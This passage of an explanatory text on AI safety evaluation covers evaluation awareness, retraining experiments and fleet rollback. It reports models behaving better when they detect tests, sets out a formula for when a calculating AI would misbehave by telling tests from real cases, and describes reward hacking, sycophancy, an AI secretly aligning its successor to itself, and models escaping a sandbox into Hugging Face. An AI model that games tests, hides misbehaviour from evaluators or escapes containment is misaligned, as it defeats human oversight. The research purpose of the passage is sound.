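Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, and the count is lower still when researchers see just a summary of its reasoning. In one experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear statements of awareness in 5.1 per cent of the full reasoning texts and 2.6 per cent of the summaries. Weaker signs, such as calling the prompt a manipulation attempt, appeared in 53 per cent of the full texts and 29 per cent of the summaries. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*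 reports that Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as if it recognised a test without any sign of this in its reasoning.

Researchers can use probes to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues built a probe for each of six open models from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At its best layer, every probe separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies to the honesty questions gave no sign that it was aware of being tested. Models were also barely more likely to mention being tested when replying to the prompts that the probe marked as most test-like than when replying to others. For most of the models, this link was no stronger than for a probe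 pointing in a random direction.

An AUROC of 0.7 at the best of many layers is modest evidence, and the signal could reflect format, since chat messages differ from test questions in format as well as purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, makes that explanation less likely because it found that the internal signal survived rewriting the prompts. Recognition of tests also seems to grow with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found a steady mathematical relationship between the two across 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion weights.

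### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may act exactly as it would have anyway. It may also behave better than it would in use, do worse on purpose if the test measures a dangerous ability, or misbehave more freely if it reasons that the scenario is a simulation without consequences. Measuring whether a model recognises a test does not show which of these it will do.

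Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made models mention tests. The model refused 34.7 per cent of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6 per cent when its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its skill, for instance at following a complicated format, and 79.8 per cent when its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its safety. A researcher who counted all mentions of a test together would miss most of this difference.

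These figures are correlations, and the most blatant requests may lead to both a refusal and a remark about safety tests. If every request counts equally, the gap between runs that mention a safety test and runs that don't narrows from 45 points to 35, so the mix of requests explains part of the gap.

To look for a cause, Zhuang and Aranguri took runs on 52 of the requests in which the model had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a remark about testing, and sampled 50 continuations of each. The compliance rate differed by 21.9 points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The direction of the effect needs confirming, because the safety remarks led to more refusals than the others according to the paper's discussion, but raised compliance according to its results section.

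Removing the remarks was harder than adding them. When the researchers cut the reasoning just before a remark and let the model continue, it made the same type of remark again 66 per cent of the time, often in the next sentence. The remarks were thus resilient, in the sense that Macar and colleagues used for the blackmail scenario. Zhuang and Aranguri think that in this model the prompt and the earlier reasoning set the tendency, and the remark only expresses it. In experiments on several other open models, adding or deleting such remarks had much smaller effects.

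Two other results suggest that recognising a test can make a model look safer. Bharadwaj summarises work by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of the open model OLMo that differ only in some additional training. The newer version mentions tests more often, and the researchers concluded that such mentions inflate measured safety. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI system with basic memory was 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test and scored 19 per cent higher on safety tests than one without. Memory might also improve safety scores for other reasons, so the second result is weaker evidence.

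### When misbehaving would pay

A model that calculated its interests would not need to be certain that a case was real before misbehaving. Suppose the accounts assistant had acquired an aim that it could serve by diverting one large payment, and that it meets N tests for every real case. It gains G if it diverts a real payment and loses L if it diverts one in a test, perhaps because the developer then retrains it. If it cannot tell tests from real cases, the odds that a given case is real are 1 to N.

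Now suppose the file contains a cue, such as a long and tedious correspondence with a supplier. Let r be how many times likelier the cue is in a real case than in a test:

r = P(cue | real) / P(cue | test).

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the case is real become r to N. The probability that it is real is then r/(r + N), and the probability that it is a test is N/(r + N). Misbehaving pays on average only if

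r·G/(r + N) > N·L/(r + N), which simplifies to r·G > N·L.

With 999 tests for every real case, the gain has to exceed the loss by these factors:

| r, how much likelier the cue is in a real case | G/L needed for misbehaviour to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 10 | 99.9 |
| 100 | about 10 |
| 500 | about 2 |

Li and colleagues' results allow a rough guess at r for the models they studied. On some sets of tests, three leading models answered "test" at least 83 per cent of the time. On a collection of real coding sessions, six models answered "test" about half the time. An answer of "real" is then at least 0.5/0.17, or about 3, times as likely for a real case as for a test, so the assistant would need a gain of roughly 340 times the loss. The two percentages come from different transcripts and questions, so this is only an illustration.

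It also uses average answers, but a calculating agent could wait for the clearest cue. Suppose 1 per cent of real cases contain a confirmation from a live bank that no test can imitate, and the rest look exactly like tests. The AUROC would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, hardly better than guessing. Yet in that 1 per cent, the assistant would know that the payment was real, and no number of tests would deter it.

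Recognising tests helps the assistant as much as recognising real cases. If 99.8 per cent of the tests contain a giveaway that real cases never have, a real case is 500 times as likely as a test to lack it, so r is 500. Only about two of the 999 tests could then pass for real, and only those deter the assistant. If a developer made 100 of the tests indistinguishable from real cases, the required gain would rise to about 100 times the loss, even if the other 899 were easy to spot. It may therefore be better to spend a testing budget on a few very realistic cases than on many ordinary ones.

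The formula assumes that developers catch every misdeed in a test and none in use. If they caught only half of those in tests, the required gain would halve. The formula also assumes that the agent calculates. Present models may not, since training may simply have left them more careful with text that resembles a safety test. A habit like that responds to the cue whatever the stakes, so raising L would not change it.

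### Taking the cues away

Unlike an employer testing an employee, a researcher can run paired tests on copies of a model. The researcher can remove suspected cues one at a time, such as the name "Acme Supplies" or the round sums, and see which change affects the model's behaviour.

Efforts to keep models from recognizing tests have worked in some settings. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios that tempted them to misbehave. Whether the models recognized the test depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. Deleting the instruction to reflect on their own reasoning eliminated recognition even in capable models. UK AISI built a tool on top of Petri that imitates the surroundings of a coding assistant at an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used it to test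 four leading models and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. But two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part, which leaves open what they would have done if they had accepted.

Models use different cues to recognize a test, and nobody can be sure of having found them all. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often gave more weight to the underlying task than to explicit signs of a test, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to treat those signs as decisive. Even after some of its replies are replaced, a real conversation can carry traces of the model that wrote it. OpenAI's method replaces the last reply in an old conversation and leaves the earlier ones in place. When Li and colleagues replaced as many as nine trailing messages, the scores still depended on which model had written the original. That finding concerns writing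 style and doesn't show that a model would think such a conversation was a test.

Someone with white-box access can instead leave the cues in place and suppress the model's response to them by steering. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, which are harmless annotations, to its code more often in tests than in use. Steering made it write code in tests as it would in use. They had computed the steering direction from the model before this training, so the method didn't depend on having seen the flaw. But they could check the result against the model's known behaviour in use, which an auditor of an ordinary model can't do.

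Anthropic tried the same approach on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Anthropic's researchers found internal features that had become stronger during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. One possible explanation is that recognising tests had been holding the misbehaviour back. However, a model that responds less to signs of fakery may also be easier to fool in real use, and some of the added misbehaviour could come from that.

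Steering has other limits. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty replies. Zhuang and Aranguri found that steering changed both the number and the kinds of remark the model made. Steering away from awareness lowered the share of safety remarks among all remarks about tests only from 43.9 to 37.7 per cent, while steering towards it lowered the share to 19.4 per cent. Steering reported to halve evaluation awareness could therefore have halved only the remarks that hardly affect refusals. Zhuang and Aranguri also cite work by Read and colleagues in which unrelated steering directions did as well as the ones designed to suppress awareness. Any steered test therefore needs a comparison with a random or unrelated direction of the same strength.

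### Judging conduct under power

Employers face this problem with staff on probation. A new clerk who knows that her first three months will decide whether she is kept on may be more careful then than afterwards. For permanent staff, unannounced inspections bring r closer to 1 because any day might be an inspection day. They stop working when someone at the front desk recognises the inspector's car.

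A machine can also be programmed to behave well only when it is inspected. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and working out how the software detected a test.

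Karnofsky gives the case as an example of what he calls the *King Lear problem*. Shakespeare's Lear asks his daughters to declare their love before he divides his kingdom among them. Two of them flatter him, then turn on him once he has given up power. Developers similarly judge an AI system while they can still modify it or shut it down, but they most need to know how it would act if they no longer could. Karnofsky doubts that either remedy for the cars would work here. Nobody should test a system by giving it a real opportunity to take control, and researchers may not understand its internals well enough to find how it distinguishes a test from a real opportunity.

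Every term that the tester controls in r·G > N·L gets worse in this situation. The gain G is far larger, and the loss L falls towards zero because nobody is left to impose it. Real control is also hard to fake, so r is likely to be high. If L is zero, the number of tests N makes no difference. This doesn't imply that a particular system would seize the opportunity, but a clean record can't rule it out, because a calculating system would have the same record as a well-behaved one.

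Karnofsky suggests two directions for research. One is to make sure that a system never deceives its developers, who could then ask it what it would do. The other is to simulate chances to take control and train the system not to take them, though a capable model might recognise the simulations. Employers have a cruder method: they extend trust in steps. A clerk approves payments of up to £100, then £1,000, then £10,000, and because each payment is real, there is no test for her to recognise. A developer could widen an AI system's powers in the same way, but this works only while someone can still take the powers back, so it can't cover the step that worried Karnofsky, after which nobody could.

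## Training again with a different seed or different data

Suppose the accounts assistant handles £100 and £1,000 payments honestly but starts hiding errors like Dana's double payment once it can approve £10,000. Its developer can re-run the case, look inside the model and question thousands of copies, but all of these methods study the model after training has fixed its weights. To find out what in the training produced the habit, the developer has to train the model again with something changed, such as the seed or the data.

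Researchers train a model several times, changing only the training seed or one part of the data, and compare the resulting models. This is a *developmental experiment*, after Lindsay's word for interventions during training.

Such an experiment can start at any stage of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token from a vast collection of text. In *post-training*, which uses far less data, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning* is any further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as one customer's old ledgers.

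### Twins, adopted children and retrained models

Psychologists who want to know how far honesty runs in families cannot raise a child twice, so they look for people whose lives already provide a comparison. A twin study compares identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average only half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their home life to the same degree, the part of the variation in honesty that goes with genes is

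2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal),

where r is the correlation between the scores of the two twins in a pair. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, the genetic part is 0.4. An adoption study compares children with the parents who raised them and with the parents whose genes they carry.

Researchers cannot enforce the assumptions behind these studies. Parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, and adoption agencies choose families instead of assigning children at random. The result also describes a whole population, so we can't tell from a figure of 0.4 whether a particular clerk would have reported Dana's error if he had never worked for a manager who punished bad news.

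A developer can run the equivalent test on a model. Suppose the assistant's training data includes 50,000 stories in which employees who report mistakes lose their jobs. The developer removes the stories, trains again, and gives both models the same accounts. Since the developer chose what to remove, no hidden difference between two families can explain the result. The developer can also train ten models each way, if the budget allows. But two models can turn out differently even with identical data, so the developer first needs to know how much difference chance makes.

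### The same data, a different seed

In an early measurement, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights. Only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final component varied.

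On the standard test, the 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tried sentences that swap subject and object. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and a model that only checks whether the two sentences use the same words, ignoring their order, would get every such pair wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The standard test had done little to expose the shortcut. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that sorted the 100 versions into a group that used sentence structure and a group that ignored word order. The two groups lay in separate regions of the space of possible weights.

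If the accounts assistant behaved like BERT, 100 versions could do equally well on ordinary bookkeeping but vary widely in how well they handle an unfamiliar kind of error.

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google repeated the pretraining as well, training BERT from scratch 25 times. One test measured the correlation between how strongly a model linked occupations with "he" or "she" and the actual share of men and women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending mainly on the pretraining seed and less on later training, while accuracy on the same sentences stayed close to 62.6 per cent. Sellam and colleagues therefore distinguish an *artifact*, one particular trained model, from the *procedure* that produced it. Ten thousand tests of one accounts assistant are good evidence about that artifact, but they don't settle what the same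 procedure would produce next time.

Training a model again with a different seed can leave its average accuracy about the same but change its individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs stood out, both after sudden jumps in training error. But models of the same size often chose different answers to the same question, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

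The same pattern appears in a safety trait. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They trained three models on each of 25 versions of the pretraining data, varying only the pretraining seed. They then ran the same safety training on each model twice, separately and with different seeds, to produce 150 models of a billion weights each. They sampled 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. Finally, they correlated these failure rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 replies.

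| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates, prompt by prompt |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

The particular pretraining run therefore affected which prompts got through far more than the data did. The data had more influence on how often a model failed overall, accounting for about 49 per cent of the variation between models, against 32 per cent for the pretraining run and 19 per cent for the post-training seed. The interval for the data is wide, however, running from 12 to 70 per cent. An automated judge decided what counted as a refusal, and it greatly overcounted failures. The researchers themselves labelled 1,200 replies from four of the models, and the gap between shared and separate runs remained, with a wide margin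 of error.

Fixing the seed does not remove the effect of chance. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and the same order of data. Models built on these reruns correlated with each other and with the originals at 0.844 on average, barely above the 0.814 for different seeds and well below the 0.985 for models that share a run. Small irregularities in GPU arithmetic apparently build up over a long training run until they matter about as much as a new seed. A developer who lost the assistant's weights could not recover the same model by repeating the training, even with a record of every setting.

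This also limits what a data experiment can hold fixed, because a model pretrained again without the 50,000 stories differs from the first model in the random variation in its training as well as in its data.

The results of fine-tuning can vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless question-and-answer data, five times per condition with different seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fulfilled. The share rose above the original model's in every condition. In the most extreme case it was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though part of that gap may come from random sampling of the replies. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training the model Qwen3-8B. Between seeds, the rate of wrongly refusing harmless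 requests differed by up to 0.080, and the rate of harmful replies by up to 0.023. Changing the training data had much larger effects than changing the seed, but two seeds are too few to show how much results can vary.

### Changing part of the data

The best-replicated data experiment here is again the one on BERT, in which Sellam and colleagues continued training each of their 25 models for 50,000 steps on text with "he" and "she" randomly swapped. The average link between occupations and gender fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a drop that would very rarely occur by chance. But individual models ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so someone who compared one model before it with a model from another seed after it could easily have concluded that the training strengthened the link.

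Experiments on larger models have had to do without such repetition. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never reads about a dangerous subject, in this case biological threats, stays ignorant of it. They used harmless questions from the same field as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all the text. For another, a program removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. For a third, a second program re-examined the flagged documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back.

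Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original four-option questions, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. On questions without answer options to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining.

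Filtering removed the models' knowledge of the subject, but they could still find an answer when the prompt included a passage containing it. Adding false documents about the subject during the final stage of training did not improve on filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the documents familiarised them with the subject's vocabulary. These results come from one released model for each version of the data. The researchers ran each fine-tuning attack four times, so their error bars show variation between runs of the same attack but not between pretraining runs.

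Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the same unfiltered model as a baseline to study a possible cause of misbehaviour in AI systems. The internet is full of stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to act. The experiment had four versions:

1. The baseline, with ordinary text.
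2. A model without most text about AI. A program removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents.
3. A model with ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems make harmful choices.
4. A model with ordinary text plus the same amount of invented documents in which AI systems face similar choices and act well.

The test gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had based the invented documents on some of the scenarios and held out the rest, to check that a model had learned more than the answers.

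| Version | Harmful choices, scenarios with matching documents | Harmful choices, scenarios kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the baseline. The drop on held-out scenarios is the best evidence that the documents taught something general. It's less clear what they taught, because choosing between two written options shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, and an assistant with access to real accounts and payments might act differently.

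Each version of the model in *Alignment Pretraining* was trained only once, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to repeat the training with other seeds. The error bars come from wording each question in eight ways.

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can use it to test what causes a behaviour. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on many unrelated questions. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a test of whether such fine-tuning merely undoes a model's earlier safety training, using a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this version gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, all in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on incorrect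 answers, it misbehaved broadly, about as much as the versions with safety training, so the broad misbehaviour did not depend on undoing safety training.

Fraser and colleagues used a similar control for harmless data. They trained a model on its own answers to the fine-tuning questions. It fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than after training on answers written by people, which suggests that new content, not the mechanics of fine-tuning, causes most of the damage. If a course in careless bookkeeping made a clerk dishonest about everything, the employer could not send the clerk, as they were before it, on the same course with different examples.

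### Models built with a known flaw

Data experiments also provide flawed models for other researchers to study. Some researchers call these *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Examples include the sandbagging models, the AuditBench models, the model with harmful examples, and the one that learned to write insecure code. Because the builders know the flaw and how it got there, they can check whether a tool finds it or a correction removes it.

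It is harder to show that a deliberately inserted flaw resembles one that arises by accident, and the point in training at which the builders insert it can reverse the result. When Tice and colleagues added harmful examples throughout training, the model did worse than the baseline before post-training but better afterwards. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of it. When they added the examples only near the end, the increase in harmful choices survived post-training. A developer testing safety training would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it works well on learned misbehaviour, depending on which of these models they used.

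### Finding out when a trait appeared

A developer can find out when a trait appeared during training by running the same test on a series of checkpoints. The trait must have appeared between the last checkpoint without it and the first one with it. If the assistant reports the double payment at steps 60,000 and 70,000 but hides it at step 80,000, the developer can search the training data from steps 70,000 to 80,000 for a cause and compare the activations of those two checkpoints.

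Closer checkpoints let a developer date more precisely when a trait appeared. Van der Wal and colleagues had 154 for each run, saved at step 0, at step 1 and each doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Across seeds and sizes, the models started to learn that "herself" goes with a woman and "himself" with a man between steps 100 and 1,000. At about the same time, they shifted sharply towards words for men when a sentence left the choice open. A developer who saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps would have found both traits already present in the first one. Each step in these runs covers about 2 million tokens, so checkpoints 1,000 steps apart have about 2 billion tokens of training between them.

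A trait may also disappear later in training. In all but the largest model size, accuracy on some tests fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tice and colleagues saw one of their models make fewer harmful choices during the last stage of pretraining, while it was still receiving documents that encouraged them. Knowing when a trait changed helps a developer look for the cause. To confirm it, the developer can go back to the checkpoint before the change and continue training without the suspect data.

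Tice and colleagues used a shared checkpoint to test the timing of their good examples. They added the documents either to the last 9 per cent of the baseline's pretraining or to an extra stage at the very end that made up about 1 per cent. After post-training, the model given documents throughout made harmful choices 13.2 per cent of the time. The model given documents only at the very end did so 15.2 per cent of the time, although it had seen about a tenth as many.

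Psychologists learn when traits appear by testing the same children every few years. If they think of a new question when the children are 20, they can't go back and ask it when the children were five. A developer who has kept checkpoints from a model's training can test those earlier versions with a new question at any time.

### How many training runs are enough

The developer now trains five assistants on the same data with different seeds, and none of them ever hides an error. The formula for clean tests of copies applies here too, with p as the share of training runs that produce the trait. For such small numbers the approximation 3/n is too rough, and the exact solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 is

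p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Suppose a developer trains an assistant five times and gets an honest one each time. A procedure that produces a dishonest assistant 45 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of giving that result, so five honest assistants only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of dishonest ones is below about 45 per cent. Lowering that bound to under 5 per cent takes more than log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4 runs, so the developer needs 59 runs that all produce honest assistants.

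| Clean runs | Trait could still occur in up to | Studies with this many runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% of runs | O'Brien and colleagues; Tice and colleagues |
| 2 | 78% | *Safety for Whom?* |
| 3 | 63% | Chang and colleagues (pretraining runs) |
| 5 | 45% | Fraser and colleagues |
| 10 | 26% | van der Wal and colleagues |
| 25 | 11% | Sellam and colleagues |
| 59 | just under 5% | None of these |
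| 100 | 3% | McCoy and colleagues (fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model) |

Testing each assistant a million times instead of a thousand would not change these figures, because the limit is the number of separate runs.

Comparing two sets of data takes more runs than people tend to expect. Suppose three of five assistants trained on the 50,000 stories hide errors, and none of the five trained without the stories do. If the stories made no difference and three of the ten assistants would have hidden errors anyway, the chance that all three would be in the first group is 10/120, or 8 per cent. The equivalent chance is 2.4 per cent for a result of four against none, and 0.4 per cent for five against none.

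For a trait that comes in degrees, the spread between runs matters most. In Chang and colleagues' study, a single model's average failure rate typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average for models trained on the same data. The 25 versions of the data differed by about as much, as their averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Ranking two versions by testing one model of each gave the opposite order from the full set of models 23.4 per cent of the time. Averaging three pretraining runs of each version reduced this typical distance to 1.99 points, which is 3.44 divided by the square root of three.

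These numbers help in judging the single runs of Tice and colleagues. If their models varied as much as Chang's, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points. The fall from 45 to 9 per cent with good examples would be more than seven standard errors, so chance would be a poor explanation for it. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent with bad examples would be just over one standard error, which chance could reasonably explain. The two studies measured different traits in models of different sizes, so Chang's figure is only a guide. But single runs would need a standard deviation of about 13 points to put the large fall in doubt.

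### Whether small experiments apply to large models

Tice and colleagues estimate that one of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a graphics processor for AI work. Fifty-nine runs of one version would take 1.18 million hours, or 135 years on a single processor. They describe their models as well behind the most capable ones. No developer is likely to repeat a leading model's pretraining dozens of times to study one trait. Holtzman and colleagues imagined an extreme case, a model too expensive for even the laboratory that built it to train again, whose scaled-down versions did not share its interesting behaviour. They expected that nobody would ever run all the experiments needed to study such models properly.

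Researchers who want to know what causes a trait in a large model therefore rely on small models, or on the last stages of training. Some results hold across sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues found that representations of grammar and meaning developed similarly in models with 14 million to 410 million weights, so findings from the small models predicted those from the larger ones. Chang and colleagues found that sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation between two models by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. The effect persisted over this sevenfold range, but commercial models are far larger.

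However, a larger model can vary much more between training runs than a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The error rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After removing the variation caused by the limited number of test questions, the researchers estimated 0.21 and 2.08. The second estimate is about ten times the first, so measuring only the smaller model would not have shown how much the larger one varies.

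Some traits can't appear in a small model. Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because their models could not carry out long tasks with software tools. A model that can't keep accounts can't hide an error in them, so a small-scale experiment on the 50,000 stories would have to measure something simpler, such as which of two replies to a manager the model prefers.

Late-stage experiments avoid this problem, because a developer can repeat the last part of training on the full-sized model. Two results suggest that they are a fair substitute for changing the data from the start. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 BERTs from scratch on the text with swapped pronouns, and the link between occupations and gender was 0.192, against 0.256 for the models that had only a short extra stage. Even with 25 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance. Tice and colleagues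 found that good examples worked nearly as well at the very end of training as throughout. Their harmful examples did not, so a late-stage result is weaker evidence about data used early in training.

A developer that only wants to know whether the assistant it now sells hides errors can test that model alone. The developer needs to consider what its training procedure tends to produce when it pretrains the next version on nearly the same data. Chang and colleagues advise that such a model may need its own search for weaknesses, because the prompts that defeated its predecessor are only a partial guide to the ones that will defeat it.

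## Stopping, rolling back and correcting every copy

Suppose the developer discovers that the accounts assistant, which thousands of customers already use, hides errors from managers who have complained about bad news. An employer who learned this about one clerk could warn or dismiss that clerk, but still wouldn't know whether the rest of the staff did the same. The developer has only one set of weights to repair, because every customer's instance runs on a copy of it.

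### From a discovered fault to a corrected fleet

The repair has five steps:

1. *Stop the instances.* The developer can end every run on its own servers between one token and the next. Stopping halfway through a batch of payments would leave some suppliers paid and others not, so it may be safer to block new tasks and let the harmless ones finish.
2. *Return to an earlier checkpoint.* If an older version reports errors honestly, customers can use that one in the meantime. They lose whatever else the newer version did better.
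3. *Retrain.* The developer can train the faulty version on examples of honest reporting, or go back to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared and continue without the data that caused it.
4. *Re-test.* The repaired model has to pass the cases that revealed the fault, new cases of the same kind, and ordinary bookkeeping, since a repair can damage other abilities.
5. *Replace every copy.* The developer puts the new weights on its servers, and every new instance uses them.

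When a developer corrects an AI model that runs on its own servers, customers don't have to do anything. A carmaker that finds a flaw in its brakes has one design to correct, but it must trace the owners, persuade them to bring their cars in, and fit each new part by hand. But if the AI developer has published the model's weights, people who downloaded them can keep using the faulty version indefinitely. Instances whose weights have changed in use may also need their own corrections.

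Replacing the copies quickly does not help with noticing the fault. The number of failures is

uses per day × failure rate × days until correction.

If the assistant handles 300,000 sets of accounts a day and hides an error in one of every 1,000, it hides 300 errors a day. A developer who takes 60 days to notice and one day to replace the weights will let through 18,300 errors. Cutting the replacement time to an hour would prevent fewer than 300 of them.

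### A faulty update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates and the company's account of the causes.

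| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
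| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the old version back, and The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users would follow later that day |

The fault was therefore live for about five days, with no correction for more than two of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

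The trial with real users shows that a realistic test can still miss a fault if it measures the wrong thing. The users were having ordinary conversations, so the model had no sign that it was being tested. But the trial recorded whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, combined to make the model more sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI restored the old version while it was still investigating, since a rollback doesn't require knowing the cause of a problem. But the rollback couldn't help users who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

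### Pausing and resuming training

A developer can also stop and rewind training. Much of the later training of current models is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before these habits developed, changed the tasks, and resumed training.

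In April the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks, including some that a model could cheat on and some that didn't work. Staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

The longer pauses came that summer. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their closed test system and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI cut off research models that could run code or reach the internet, then restored their access one workload at a time. OpenAI announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run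 stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller runs were still waiting on 1 September. Anthropic suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and it suspended hacking tests run by outside testers until they agreed to new precautions.

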